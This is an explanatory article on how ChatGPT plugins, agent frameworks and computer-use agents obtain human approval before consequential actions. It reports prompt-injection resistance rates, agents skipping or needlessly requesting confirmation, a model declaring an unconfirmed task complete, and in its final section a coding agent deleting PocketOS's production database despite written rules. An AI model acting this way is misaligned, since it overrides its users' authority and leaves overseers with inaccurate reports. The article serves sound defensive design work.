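Hyunje_kim, in *Clarification needed on rejection feedback*, reported a rejection under an earlier form of this review. OpenAI said that one or more annotations didn't appear to match the tool's behaviour, but the part of its message that the developer quoted didn't name the tool. The developer suspected one that created a session on the company's own server and was labelled read-only, and proposed marking it as writing data but neither destructive nor open-world. If that diagnosis was right, the mistake was minor, but mistakes of this kind can mean that the user isn't asked for approval. The developer had submitted the app around December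 and hoped not to wait that long again. Someone apparently involved in the reviews replied that they were trying to catch such errors in the submission form instead, and conceded that openWorldHint "isn't super well-defined".

After publication, OpenAI scans each plugin's server daily and compares the tools with the definitions it has approved. A new tool stays unavailable until it passes the automated checks. If a developer changes a label, the old definition stays in effect until the new one passes.

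However, these scans compare descriptions, input formats and labels. OpenAI keeps a copy of the definition but not of the server's code, and tool calls go to the live server. Its documentation warns that server changes take effect before a scan can discover them. A tool that only read data when reviewed could start deleting it a week later under the same name and label. OpenAI might learn of this from user reports or a later investigation and remove the plugin, but by then the data may be gone.

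### What remains with the developer

According to the guidelines, annotations "inform client safeguards" but don't grant permission. They also don't replace login and scope checks, input validation, or "human confirmation for irreversible operations".

Most of this is the developer's job. OpenAI's *Security & Privacy* page for plugin developers tells them to verify the token's scope on every tool call and to check every input on the server, even when the model supplied it. These checks are needed because a label on cancel_booking doesn't show whether the booking belongs to the person asking to cancel it.

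Human confirmation is harder to place. The same page tells developers to require it for irreversible operations, and also to use the host's confirmation prompts for destructive actions. But ChatGPT decides whether that prompt appears, and the user's settings affect the decision. OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* lists four levels:

| Setting | Reading | Changes |
|---|---|---|
| Always ask | ChatGPT asks | ChatGPT asks |
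| Allow read actions | No prompt | ChatGPT asks |
| Allow low-risk actions | No prompt if low-risk | No prompt if low-risk; otherwise ChatGPT may ask or refuse |
| Allow all actions | No prompt | No prompt for supported actions |

The last level isn't a standard account-wide setting, but it may be available for a single app or connected account. Michael and Roesner found no such option in mid-2026. The approval card can also include an "Always allow" button, but the button doesn't appear for actions that need additional safety review or for members of company workspaces. In those workspaces, an administrator can choose the level for everyone or for each app.

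Developers lost a guarantee in the move from GPTs to plugins. OpenAI undertook to ask the user every time if a developer set the old flag to true, and it makes no such promise for destructiveHint. It says that actions such as purchases, deletions and sent messages may need additional review, but it doesn't publish how the labels affect its assessment of risk. The change reduces the conflict of interest, since a developer can no longer offer "always allow" on a payment just by changing one line. However, OpenAI's guidance makes developers responsible for a confirmation that only OpenAI can guarantee, unless they build their own.

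Developers can add their own confirmation step. A plugin can have its own interface inside ChatGPT, where OpenAI blocks the browser's standard confirmation box but the developer can add a button. The developer can also send the user to a page on the company's own website. Either way, the user may have to confirm the same action twice, and developers already complain about one prompt.

### A hotel plugin under both systems

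OpenAI's example of a consequential action was booking a hotel room and paying for it. Suppose a hotel chain offers four operations: searching for rooms, holding a room for an hour free of charge, booking and paying, and cancelling. The developer has used HTTP methods conventionally and, under the old system, set no flags.

| Operation | Old system: what the guest saw | New labels: read-only / destructive | New system, with "Allow read actions" |
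|---|---|---|---|
| Search (GET) | A prompt with "always allow" | true / false | No prompt |
| Hold (POST) | A prompt every time | false / false | A prompt |
| Book and pay (POST) | A prompt every time | false / true | Payment on the hotel's website |
| Cancel (DELETE) | A prompt every time | false / true | A prompt |

The open-world label can be set to false for all four, because the plugin works only with the chain's rooms and the guest's account. The label would have to be true for a plugin that searched the whole web for rooms.

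The hold is the hardest action to label. It changes the hotel's records, so it can't be read-only, but it only adds an entry that soon expires. If it replaced an earlier hold or took a non-refundable deposit, the developer would have to label it destructive. A guest who chose "Allow low-risk actions" might see no prompt for a free hold, but that depends on OpenAI's assessment, and OpenAI gives creating a record as an example of an action that may need more review.

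Booking and paying is clearly destructive in OpenAI's sense, even with free cancellation, because being able to undo an action doesn't determine its label. But the label hardly matters here, since the hotel probably couldn't publish this operation. The guidelines require external checkout, except for a few marketplace partners, so the plugin would have to send the guest to the hotel's own site to pay. Read literally, they also limit commerce to physical goods, which would exclude hotel stays, although the only travel services they ban by name are "high-chargeback, fraud-prone, or abusive" ones. For payments, OpenAI has moved the final approval from the platform to the service. The hotel can show the price, dates and cancellation terms together, and it receives the guest's click directly.

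No such rule covers cancellation. The guest could lose the price of a non-refundable room, and the old system would have prompted the guest every time unless the developer had changed the flag. Under the new system, a guest who once chose "Allow all actions" for the hotel's app may get no prompt, and the hotel can't tell from an MCP call whether ChatGPT showed one. The hotel could move cancellation to its website as well, but OpenAI forbids plugins to offer a worse version of a feature than the company's own site does, and a reviewer might decide that the move breaks this rule. The hotel would do better to show the booking and the amount the guest could lose inside the plugin, with a button the guest presses to cancel, and to prevent the model from calling the cancelling operation.

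## Agent frameworks: the application must switch approval on

A developer who builds a product on an agent framework can't rely on ChatGPT to ask for approval, because the developer's own product is the host. The framework supplies code that pauses the agent before a tool call and resumes it afterwards. The developer still has to choose which calls to pause, build the approval screen, and make sure the right person is answering. In the three frameworks compared here, agents run their tools without asking unless the developer configures approval.

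Amazon Bedrock Agents is a cloud service from Amazon Web Services (AWS). The OpenAI Agents SDK is a library for Python and JavaScript. LangChain is a library that works with many companies' models and uses a companion library, LangGraph, to save an agent's progress. According to *Amazon Bedrock Agents Classic maintenance mode*, AWS launched Bedrock Agents in November 2023, has since renamed it Agents Classic, and closed it to new customers on 30 July 2026. The service's two approval mechanisms are still worth studying because they divide the work between framework and application at different points.

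### A refund through Bedrock's two mechanisms

Suppose an online shop runs a support agent with two tools, get_order and issue_refund. A customer writes that the blender from order 1182 arrived cracked and asks whether she can have her €80 back.

Without an approval step, the agent may look up the order and send the money straight away, even though the customer may have preferred a new blender. AWS's *Implement human-in-the-loop confirmation with Amazon Bedrock Agents* shows the same problem with an assistant that books employees' leave. The employee may only have wanted to know whether the leave was possible, or may have mistyped the date.

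Bedrock's simpler mechanism is user confirmation. AWS's *Get user confirmation before invoking action group function* describes the exchange, which for the refund would go like this:

1. The developer enables confirmation for issue_refund. AWS's *FunctionDefinition* lists this setting as optional.
2. The model decides to call issue_refund for order 1182 and €80. Bedrock holds the call and sends the shop's application the function name, the arguments and an invocation ID.
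3. The application shows the customer the order and the amount, with one button to confirm and another to refuse.
4. The application sends back CONFIRM or DENY.
5. On CONFIRM, the agent issues the refund with the arguments the customer saw. On DENY, it doesn't.

The other mechanism, return of control, starts the same way, but Bedrock never runs the refund. AWS's *Return control to the agent developer by sending elicited information* explains that the application receives the call, carries it out with its own code, and sends the result back under the same invocation ID so the model can continue the conversation. Before paying, the application can show the customer an editable form, check the order, reduce the amount or refuse. The agent needs no access to the payment system, so it can't pay anyone by itself.

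In Bedrock, developers switch on return of control for a whole group of actions. If get_order is in the same group as issue_refund, Bedrock also hands every order lookup to the application, so it is better to put issue_refund in its own group.

An editable form creates a new risk because the user can change a request after the agent has checked it. In AWS's leave assistant example, an employee with five days left asks for three, and the agent checks the balance and returns control. If the employee then changes the request to 100 days, only the application's own validation can stop it. In the shop, a customer could change €80 to €800 in the same way.

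Return of control doesn't guarantee that a person approves anything. In AWS's example, an agent needs the weather in Seattle, and the application fetches it without asking anyone to approve the request. That's fine for weather, but a developer could handle refunds the same way. Return of control lets the application intervene, but the developer decides whether it does.

### The same refund in the other two frameworks

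In the OpenAI Agents SDK, the developer sets needs_approval on issue_refund to true or to a function that checks each call and could, for example, pause only refunds above €50. OpenAI's *Human-in-the-loop* explains that when a call needs approval, the run stops and returns a list of pending calls, the application approves or rejects each one, and the run continues from its saved state. This also works if a second agent, working for the first, proposed the refund. The setting isn't available for shell commands in environments that OpenAI hosts, and when an agent operates a computer, one approval can cover several actions, such as moving the pointer and clicking, as OpenAI's *Human-in-the-loop* for JavaScript notes.

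In LangChain, the developer lists tool names and the answers a reviewer may give for each. According to LangChain's *Human-in-the-loop*, a reviewer can approve the call, edit its arguments, reject it, or respond in place of the tool. "Respond" is meant for tools that ask a person something, and it is easy to misuse because the model treats the reply as a successful result. If a manager means to refuse a refund but uses "respond" to write "I've dealt with this one", the agent could tell the customer that her money is on its way.

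| Question | Bedrock Agents | OpenAI Agents SDK | LangChain with LangGraph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who marks a tool as needing approval? | The developer, for one action or a whole group | The developer, on the tool | The developer, in a list of tool names or in the tool's code |
| Who displays the request? | The application | The application | The application |
| Who verifies the approver? | The application | The application | The application |
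| What is stored during the pause? | A Bedrock session, with an invocation ID that links the answer to the call | A run state with the application's data, pending calls and earlier approvals | The agent's progress, in storage the developer must supply |
| What happens if the developer configures nothing? | The agent runs the action | The tool runs | The tool runs |

Verifying the approver is probably the easiest of these duties to overlook. The framework receives a "yes" from the application's code and can't determine whether the customer, a manager or the code itself produced it. A sample in OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* prints "Approval required" and approves the cancellation of an order on the next line, without asking anybody. The sample is there to show the commands, and OpenAI's longer example does ask a person. But a developer who copied the short one would have an application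 that approves every request without anyone reviewing it.

### Work that runs twice

The program that requested approval may have shut down by the time a manager responds. The framework therefore saves the agent's progress and rebuilds it later, and the rebuilding causes several faults.

LangGraph divides an agent's work into steps called nodes. After pausing for an answer, it restarts the current node from the beginning, so any code before the pause runs again. If one node issues the €80 refund and then asks a manager whether to add a €10 voucher, the manager's answer restarts the node and the customer receives a second €80 refund.

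LangChain's *Interrupts* tells developers to put such actions after the pause or in a separate node, or else to make them idempotent (harmless to repeat). Some developers find this awkward. In the forum thread *Pre-interrupt() code re-runs on resume*, a team that wanted certain work to happen exactly once asked whether a node could detect that it was resuming. The team had found an internal marker for this, but it also switched on during ordinary retries.

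A refund can also be paid twice when a manager answers several requests together. LangChain warns that if one answer is invalid in *HumanInTheLoopMiddleware*, the tools for the others may already have run even though their requests still appear as pending. A manager who answers them again would issue those refunds a second time. LangChain advises developers to check all the answers first or to send them one at a time.

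The best protection is an idempotency key, a unique code that the application sends with the refund. If a payment service that supports such keys receives the same code again, it returns the original result instead of paying twice. The developer has to create and save the key before the pause, because a node that generates a random key will generate a different one when it restarts. The tool call's ID would also work if the same call runs again, but not if the model proposes the refund again, because the new call has a new ID. A key tied to the customer's return, such as the return number, works in both cases.

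The pause can also fail to happen at all. LangGraph stops a node by raising an exception, the signal that programs normally use for errors. If a developer wraps the pause in a general error handler, the handler catches the exception and the request never reaches the manager. If the code then carries on, it issues the refund without approval.

### Approving one refund and running another

When a LangGraph node contains several questions for the user, LangGraph matches the saved answers to them by position. Suppose a node reads a list of waiting refunds from a database and requests a manager's approval for each. The manager approves the first, for €80. If somebody adds a €600 refund to the top of the list before the node restarts, the saved "yes" will apply to the €600 refund instead. LangChain gives such a loop as an example of what to avoid. Its newer per-call mode for tool approvals ties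 each answer to the ID of one request. LangChain recommends this mode for new agents, but the older one is still the default.

LangChain can also ignore a manager's rejection. Developers can write a rule for when a tool should pause, and LangChain runs that rule again on resuming. For example, a shop might require approval only outside office hours. The agent proposes a refund at 8:55, and the manager rejects it at 9:05. The office is now open, so the rule no longer requires approval, and LangChain ignores the rejection and runs the refund. LangChain warns that the rule must give the same result both times, which in practice means basing it on the call's arguments and not on the clock, running totals or anything else that changes.

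Editing a proposed call can lead the model to repeat it. If the manager cuts the €80 refund to €40 because the customer is keeping the blender, the conversation still shows the model's original proposal, so the model may issue a second refund for the apparently missing €40. LangChain warns that large edits can lead to repeated execution, and it now adds a note telling the model that a reviewer changed the call on purpose and that it must not repeat the original. The model may not follow this note, so the shop's payment code should also limit total refunds per order.

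Approvals can also be too broad from the start. By default, the OpenAI SDK applies an approval to a single call. But if the application passes the option always_approve, it becomes a standing approval for that tool for the rest of the run, so approving an €80 refund also permits one for €8,000. Symfony's *Human-in-the-Loop Tool Confirmation*, a guide for the PHP web framework, has sample code that stores an "always" answer under the tool's name. The prompt shows only that name, so the user would approve "issue_refund" without seeing an amount. AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* is stricter. It recommends that developers limit each standing approval to a specific command, form of arguments or resource. For riskier operations, it recommends ruling out standing approvals or asking for them again at set intervals.

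A refund application can guard against changes after approval by binding the approval to the exact arguments. It records the tool, order number, amount, currency and recipient that the approver saw, then compares them with the call immediately before paying. If anything differs, it discards the approval and asks again. When a manager edits the amount, the application binds the approval to the edited version. The comparison belongs in the payment code because an earlier check can't catch a later change. For validation in general, OpenAI similarly recommends placing checks next to the tool that causes the effect.

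### Approvals that arrive too late

LangGraph waits indefinitely for an answer. LangChain's *interrupt* says an agent can resume "even after months", and Cloudflare's *Human in the loop* lists "months or years" as the typical wait for one of its approval patterns. A long wait is useful when a reviewer is on holiday, but a refund request from March may be wrong by June. The shop may have sent a replacement, or the customer may have recovered the money through her bank. The order number and amount haven't changed, so comparing arguments won't reveal the problem. The application has to read the order again before it pays the refund, and it should give each approval request an expiry date.

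Both of Bedrock's mechanisms leave expiry to the application. AWS recommends a safe fallback when nobody answers, which usually means blocking the action. Temporal makes software that runs long workflows, and the example in its *Human-in-the-loop AI agent* cancels a risky action after a rejection or a timeout. In its guidance for cybersecurity agents, OpenAI tells developers to refuse the action if review times out or becomes unavailable, which seems equally right for actions involving money.

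The software can also change during the wait. Suppose the agent proposes a refund of 8000 while issue_refund counts in cents. If the developer switches the tool to whole euros before the manager answers, the approved €80 becomes €8,000. OpenAI suggests saving a version marker with the paused run so that the application can resume it with the matching code. The saved run also holds the application's own data, and OpenAI warns developers not to leave secrets in it. The saved run contains approvals too, so the developer should protect it against tampering.

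A developer can instead make the program block while it waits for a reviewer. On Bedrock AgentCore, AWS's newer service for running agents, the blocked program then stops answering health checks, and AWS ends the session after 15 minutes.

### Approval by the user and by an administrator

The customer's confirmation shows that she wants a refund and that the agent has the right order, but not that the shop owes her €80. She gains from saying yes, and a dishonest customer could write false claims or a prompt injection into the chat and then confirm the refund herself. AWS recommends user confirmation as a defence against prompt injection. This works when the user is the likely victim, but in a refund the likely victim is the shop, so the shop needs its own approver.

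Agno, the maker of another agent framework, separates these cases. Reading files or searching a database needs no approval. The user approves actions such as sending an email or changing a record. A designated approver, whom Agno calls an admin, decides on refunds, new access permissions, software releases and the deletion of customer data. In Agno's example, a user asks an agent for a $10,000 refund. A developer can require both approvals for one tool, so the user confirms the request and the admin accepts the amount.

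The choice depends mainly on who would bear the loss and who knows enough to judge:

| Action | Who should approve | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Delete a user's own holiday photos | The user | Only the user knows which ones matter |
| Email a user's colleagues | The user | The message goes out in the user's name |
| Refund a customer | The customer and the shop | She chooses the remedy, and the shop pays |
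| Delete a company's customer records | An administrator | The loss falls on people other than the one asking |

Agno, which has a product to sell, claims that most frameworks lack an administrator level of approval. The claim fits the three frameworks in this comparison, which have no built-in way to check the approver's rank. A developer can add an administrator level by sending the pending call to a manager's screen instead of the customer's. AWS recommends its workflow service, Step Functions, for separate reviewers. The workflow pauses and issues a token, and an approval application shows the case to the reviewer and returns the token with the decision. The reviewer needs to see the proposed action, the agent's reasons, its data sources and the likely consequences. The application should log who decided and when.

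Two approvals can conflict. If the customer confirms a refund of €80 and the manager reduces it to €40, the customer hasn't approved the new amount. She might prefer to send the blender back, so the application should ask her again before paying.

Approval in these frameworks does not always involve a person. One of Agno's two approval types, "audit", lets the action run and records it afterwards, so nobody approves it. Google's Agent Development Kit lets a "supervising system" confirm an action in place of a person, according to its documentation page *Get action confirmation for ADK Tools*. The OpenAI SDK allows code to approve some kinds of tool automatically. An "approved" log entry is therefore weak evidence that a person reviewed the action, unless the application recorded who approved it.

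### What the makers say about responsibility

In their technical guides, the makers mostly assign the approval step to the application. OpenAI writes, "Your application approves or rejects the pending items." AWS writes of Bedrock's two mechanisms, "Both patterns assume the application is the component implementing the human approval UX" (the screens the user sees). Cloudflare says the developer of the application or agent introduces the pause in two of its three patterns, and the developer of the MCP server introduces it in the third, MCP elicitation.

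A safeguard in OpenAI's own products doesn't necessarily come with its developer library. Its coding agent, Codex, has an automatic review, but applications built with the Agents SDK don't inherit it. OpenAI tells their developers, "Add review and enforcement to your own harness," where the harness is the software around the model.

These statements set out what developers need to build. Who repays the shop for a wrong refund still depends on contracts and the law, but the statements make it hard for a developer to claim afterwards that the framework was supposed to ask for approval.

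### Should approval be on by default?

The argument for leaving approval off is that only the application developer knows what a tool does. The framework has only the name issue_refund and its two arguments, which don't show whether the tool sends real money or play money in a test system, or whether €5 is trivial to the shop or a day's profit. Some agents also run overnight, when nobody is there to approve an action, and an agent on LangGraph would then wait indefinitely. AWS warns that people asked to review everything start to approve without checking.

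But developers can forget to require approval, and an agent without an approval step still works in testing. LangChain makes this mistake easy because it automatically approves any tool missing from the developer's list of tools that need approval. If a developer renames issue_refund to refund_order and doesn't update the list, the agent can issue refunds without approval. Strands Agents' *Human in the Loop* describes the opposite design. Its approval handler asks the user before every tool call that the developer hasn't allowed or marked as trusted. The developer still has to add the handler, but after that, forgetting to list a tool only leads to an unnecessary question.

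A framework can't safely fill the gap with rules based on a tool's name or a query's first word. Symfony's guide has a sample rule that runs a tool without approval if its name contains a word such as "read", "get" or "list". This rule would allow delete_mailing_list, which contains "list", and forget_customer, which contains "get". A LangChain sample runs database queries without review if they begin with SELECT, the usual command for reading data, but in some databases a SELECT query can call a function that changes data.

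The strongest case is for frameworks to ask by default before running any tool the developer hasn't classified, at least in products where a person is present to answer. None of these makers publishes figures on how often developers omit approval, so the size of the benefit is unknown. For agents that run unattended, the framework could refuse to start until the developer has marked whether each tool needs approval. OpenAI already requires labels in its plugin directory. A careless developer could still mark every tool as safe, but only one at a time, and the shop could later see who had decided that refunds needed no approval.

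## Computer-use agents: a model trained to ask

LangChain's approval lists and OpenAI's plugin labels both require named operations, which a computer-use agent mostly doesn't use. It looks at a screenshot, then moves the pointer, clicks and types as a person would. In one example from OpenAI's developer guide, the model requests a left click at position 405, 157 to select a search box, then types "penguin". On another page, a click at the same position could pay for a flight, and the software that runs it would receive an identical request.

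OpenAI relies mostly on the model to work out from the page which clicks matter, and trained it to stop and ask the user before making them. If the host asked before every click, even a short form would produce a dozen questions, and users would soon stop reading them.

### Operator and ChatGPT agent

OpenAI released Operator, an agent with its own web browser, as a research preview in January 2025. The accompanying safety report, *Operator System Card* (2025), separates tasks (what the user wants) from actions (the steps towards it). OpenAI graded both by how much harm they could do and how easily someone could reverse it. If the task is to buy shoes, searching for them is a harmless action, but Operator should ask the user to confirm before it completes the purchase, as it should before sending an email or deleting a calendar event.

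OpenAI also ran the agent without any safeguards on 100 prompts resembling expected use and found 13 errors. The user could have reversed eight within minutes. The other five were harder to undo or potentially serious: an email to the wrong person, two bulk removals of email labels, a medication reminder with the wrong date, and a wrong item in a food order.

OpenAI says that confirmations reduced this risk by about 90%, but doesn't explain how it arrived at the figure. Any reduction depends on the user noticing the mistake when asked to confirm, and some mistakes, such as a wrong date on a reminder, are easy to miss.

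Asking on the screen lets the user see what the action will affect, which is one advantage over the dialogs in earlier sections. When a user told Operator to delete all emails under a "GitHub Notifications" label, it selected the emails and then asked whether to proceed. The user could look at the selected emails instead of an identifier like "event123".

Operator also refused some tasks outright, such as bank transactions and stock trades. On sites where mistakes could be serious, such as email services, OpenAI required the user to supervise. This "watch mode" paused the agent whenever the user became inactive or left the page. Watch mode could detect whether the user was present but not whether they were paying attention, and it removed much of the benefit of delegating the task.

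ChatGPT agent, released in July 2025, combined Operator's browser with research tools, a terminal for running code, and connections to services such as Google Drive. It kept all three safeguards. Once the agent entered a sensitive context, such as a logged-in bank account, watch mode stayed on for the rest of the task. OpenAI said at the time that it might reconsider this rule.

At least one later product allows much less supervision. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, can also operate desktop applications. According to *Computer Use*, a page in OpenAI's Codex documentation, the agent asks for permission to use an application and may ask again before sensitive or disruptive actions. But a user who enables "locked use" can let it keep working after their Mac locks, for example while directing it from another device.

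### What the confirmation tests measure

OpenAI wrote, ran and marked the following tests itself. They cover models it has since replaced, so the scores are useful mainly as history.

| Date | Agent | Confirmation recall | Results for particular actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | Operator, based on GPT-4o | 92% | None given |
| May 2025 | Operator, based on o3 | 94% | Financial transactions: 100% |
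| July 2025 | ChatGPT agent | 91.0% | Financial transactions and permission changes: 100%; high-stakes messages: 99.9% |

Recall is the share of cases needing confirmation in which the agent asked for it. The January test had 607 tasks in 20 categories of risky action, so a recall of 92% means the agent failed to ask in roughly 49 tasks.

The apparent decline between May and July in the table is probably misleading. In OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), the two older versions of Operator score 90.8% and 92.1%, below the 92% and 94% OpenAI had previously published for them. OpenAI (2025) had reused the January test in May, so either the test or its marking changed by July, or scores vary a little from run to run. OpenAI also calls 91.0% an underestimate because many of the recorded failures were false negatives, presumably cases where the agent had asked but the marking missed it.

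The results for critical actions are more reassuring, since failing to ask does the most harm there. However, OpenAI doesn't say how many cases the 100% is based on. If real use resembled the test, even a 99.9% rate would leave a thousand of every million messages unconfirmed.

Recall also doesn't measure unnecessary questions, so an agent that asked before every click would score 100%. OpenAI looks for this fault in a different test. Its *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) describes taking anonymized conversations from an earlier model, having GPT-5.4 generate a new final reply to each, and labelling the results automatically. One label was "Requesting Unnecessary Confirmations", a habit OpenAI had found in GPT-5.1 and lists among deceptive behaviours. Because the test uses ordinary ChatGPT conversations, it can't show how often an agent filling out a web form asks for confirmation unnecessarily.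 To show that, OpenAI would need to publish the share of confirmations that were unnecessary alongside recall.

Two more tests concern accidental destruction of data. One measures whether the model preserves the user's changes and avoids destructive mistakes. GPT-5.4 did about as well on it as the earlier GPT-5.3-Codex. The other measures whether the agent can undo its own work and leave the user's alone after a long session in which both it and a simulated user have made changes. OpenAI trained GPT-5.4 to do this and reports that it does much better than earlier models.

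The second ability matters because asking for confirmation can't replace it. Suppose an agent has been editing a report while the user corrected two paragraphs in the same file. The user then asks the agent to undo its changes. If the agent confuses the two sets of edits, it may ask "Shall I revert my changes?", get a yes, and delete the user's corrections.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) still tests destructive actions and confirmations separately. For GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, OpenAI claims it is significantly less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to take potentially destructive actions such as unauthorized transactions. The agency Tenten gives a second-hand account of OpenAI's internal computer-use test, in which unintended behaviour fell from 22.0% with Sol to 2.4% with Astra. With automatic review, the rates were 4.3% and 1.8%. If these figures are right, automatic review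 reduced unintended behaviour far more in Sol, the weaker model, but they cover unintended behaviour in general, not missed confirmations.

### From a trained policy to a written one

Until early 2026, OpenAI trained the model to follow a single policy on when to ask for confirmation. Developers with different needs could not change the policy, and OpenAI could change it only by retraining the model.

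OpenAI describes GPT-5.4, released in March 2026, as its first general-purpose model with built-in computer use. It trained the model to follow both the platform's own policy for high-risk actions and a policy that the developer writes into the developer message, the standing instructions an application sends to the model. OpenAI now supplies the confirmation policy as text in the system message, both in ChatGPT and in the API, the interface that developers' software calls.

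OpenAI can therefore correct a mistake in the policy quickly. Developers can change when the model asks for approval. OpenAI could also let users set a stricter policy for themselves, though it didn't offer this at release.

Developers can't change the platform's policy for high-risk actions. It outranks their own under OpenAI's instruction hierarchy, which determines whose instructions the model should follow when they conflict. But OpenAI doesn't list these actions in the card, so a developer who writes "never ask before paying" has to test whether the model obeys, and the result could change if OpenAI revises its policy text. Adding confirmations should be simpler, since a stricter developer policy doesn't conflict with the platform's.

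GPT-5.4's training makes it more likely to follow both policies, but the policies are only instructions, so they can't stop a click if the model misjudges the page.

### The three levels and the developer's duties

The best published account of the default is the three levels in OpenAI's guide to connecting a browser or desktop. These levels are recommendations to developers and may not match the text OpenAI gives the model.

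| Level | Examples | Is permission in the first request enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Hand over to the user | The last step of changing a password; getting past a browser's security warning or a paywall | No, the user has to do it |
| Always confirm | Deleting data; buying; sending or submitting something in the user's name; changing access rights; running newly downloaded software | No, the agent asks immediately before the action |
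| Prior approval | Logging in to a site the user named; uploading, moving or renaming files; sharing particular sensitive data | Yes, if the user was explicit |

The agent should do as much safe work as it can and ask only when the next action is risky. It may combine several risky actions in one question if they are imminent and well defined. It has to ask earlier when sensitive data is involved. OpenAI counts typing such data into a form as sending it, so the agent must ask before it types, not just before it submits the form. This makes sense because many websites transmit text as it is typed.

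Accepting another company's "are you sure?" warnings is listed under prior approval, so the agent may do it if the user gave permission in advance. A shop that added such a warning as an approval step therefore can't assume that a person has read it. CAPTCHA puzzles, which websites use to keep software out, are in the middle group, so the agent may solve one after the user confirms.

An earlier version of the guide, OpenAI's *Computer use*, had the same three levels and told developers to treat the confirmation policy as part of product design. The current version is firmer and requires developers to apply the rules in the application and in the environment where the agent works. It adds that instructions to the model "do not replace" these rules and that the model's request to act "is not user permission".

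Developers have to write quite a lot of code to handle confirmations. The model can send several actions in one batch, and the application has to stop before the first one that needs confirmation. If the user declines, the application must tell the model which actions ran and which didn't. Text on a web page or in a document never counts as permission. OpenAI also tells developers to isolate the browser, allow only listed sites and actions, limit the length of a run, and check the actual result instead of relying on the model's report.

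OpenAI recommends that GPT-6 Astra operate the browser by writing short programs. This makes the application's job harder because a single program can fill out a form and submit it. In OpenAI's sample, a person must approve each program by typing "yes", which OpenAI describes as a conservative demonstration. Most users can't read code, so this would give them little protection. Developers can protect them better by restricting the functions the program may use. If the only function that submits a form pauses for the user's approval, the program can't submit the form without it, provided it has no other way to reach the form.

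### Questions that never reach the user

Even when a model asks for approval at the right moment, the application can answer without involving a person. The 2025 preview of OpenAI's computer-use tool could attach a safety check to an action that looked sensitive, and the action didn't take effect until the application acknowledged the check. Steel's *Drive a browser with OpenAI Computer Use*, a guide from a company that hosts browsers for agents, comes with starter code that acknowledges every check automatically, so no person reviews the action. Steel tells developers to turn this off for real use and have a person approve each check.

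A developer on OpenAI's forum reported the opposite problem in May 2025. The thread *How to Acknowledge “Confirming action with user” When No pending_safety_checks Are Present?* describes a model that stopped to confirm an action, as it had been trained to do. Its response contained no safety check to acknowledge, so the application had no way to pass on the user's answer. When the developer repeated the request, the model ended the task as completed.

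In OpenAI's sample program for the current method, when the model sends a message without a tool call, the program prints it and ends the run. If the message is "Shall I submit the claim?", the user sees the question but can't reply. OpenAI tells developers to put such questions to the user before continuing, so they have to extend the sample to accept a reply.

### An application that files expenses

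Suppose a company builds an application that uses an agent to enter travel expenses on its expense website. An employee selects four receipts from a trip to Leeds, totalling £227, and asks the agent to claim them. The agent has to log in, upload the receipts, type the amounts, save a draft and submit the claim to a manager.

In the first version, the agent also asks before saving each draft, as might be expected of a model trained to confirm changes outside the conversation. This is a nuisance, since a draft doesn't trigger a payment and the employee can delete it. The developer therefore says in the developer message that the agent may save and edit drafts without asking, but that before submitting, it must show the trip, the total and the number of receipts, and wait for approval.

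This is close to a sample instruction in OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.4*, under which the model proceeds if a step is reversible and low-risk, and asks if it is irreversible or has effects outside the system. Applied to the whole task, the policy looks like this:

| Step | OpenAI's level | The application's rule |
|---|---|---|
| Log in and upload the receipts | Prior approval | The start screen names the website and the files, and the employee presses "Start" |
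| Type the amounts and dates | Prior approval, if specific | The start screen covers these receipts only |
| Type new bank details | Prior approval, if specific | The agent asks first |
| Save or edit the draft | Not listed | No confirmation |
| Submit the claim | Always confirm | The agent asks every time |

The exception for drafts does not cover the bank details, because the agent shares them as soon as it types them and the employee agreed only to a claim for four receipts. A careless developer might think it does, since the details are part of the draft.

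The developer also needs to write code that holds the submission until the user approves it. One of OpenAI's samples permits only a left click inside the outline of one control on the page, and checks the position again just before clicking in case the page has changed. The expense application could use the same technique to catch any click on "Submit".

That gate would not catch every submission, because the agent can also submit a form by pressing Enter. The application could instead hold the request that the browser sends to the expense system, however the agent submits the claim, show the employee the £227 claim, and send the request only after the employee approves. OpenAI's samples already use the browser software to block a page's requests, so this needs no unusual technology.

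Suppose the model sends a batch of actions that types an amount, saves the draft and clicks "Submit". The application runs the first two actions, then asks the employee to approve the third. If the employee refuses because a receipt is missing, the application reports to the model that the draft exists and that the claim hasn't gone to the manager. Without this report, the model might continue as if the whole batch had run and tell the employee that the claim is finished.

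If the expense system offers an account that can write drafts but not submit them, the simplest solution is to give the agent that account. The employee then opens the draft and presses "Submit". This takes one click, and the agent cannot submit the draft even if both the model and the application's code are wrong.

### The habit and the gate

The model's trained habit of asking for approval is most valuable when an interface changes. If the expense system moves its "Submit" button and renames it "Send to approver", a gate that looks for the old button will let the click through, but the model will read the new label and probably still ask. The habit also helps on websites that no developer has examined.

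But the model reads the attacker's text as well as the button labels. In July 2025, ChatGPT agent ignored irrelevant instructions in 95% of test cases with its visual browser. When an attack required it to fetch sensitive data, it resisted in only 67% of cases, compared with 75% for the o3 version of Operator. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra is significantly more robust to prompt injection than GPT-5.6 Sol. Hidden text can also stop the model from asking for approval, as with the calendar invitation. The confirmation tests measure how often an agent asks in the cases OpenAI prepared, so high recall is weak evidence that the agent would still ask during such an attack. Ordinary written instructions have also failed to restrain agents when no attacker was involved.

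An approval gate in code doesn't depend on the model's judgment, but it works only where someone has added it. A developer can reduce the gaps by blocking everything except known actions. The agent will then get stuck when the expense system's page changes, which is annoying but much better than submitting an unapproved claim.

ChatGPT can't do this for the whole web, because OpenAI doesn't know what each button on millions of sites will do. OpenAI has to rely heavily on the model's habit of asking, with monitoring and refusals to catch some of the failures. The developer of the expense application has only one website and one button that matters, so letting the model decide whether to ask before pressing it would be hard to excuse.

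## Data deleted without approval: PocketOS, an inbox and 290 reports

On Friday 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company whose software car rental firms use for reservations, payments and customer records. No attacker was involved, and nobody had asked the agent to delete anything. PocketOS had given it written rules about destructive commands. The deletion request passed through products from Anthropic, Cursor and Railway, and any of these companies, or PocketOS itself, could have stopped it.

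### The deletion at PocketOS

The founder, Jer Crane, published his account on X the next day as *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. PocketOS used Cursor, an AI code editor, with Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, and rented its database storage from the cloud host Railway. In Crane's telling, the deletion happened in five steps:

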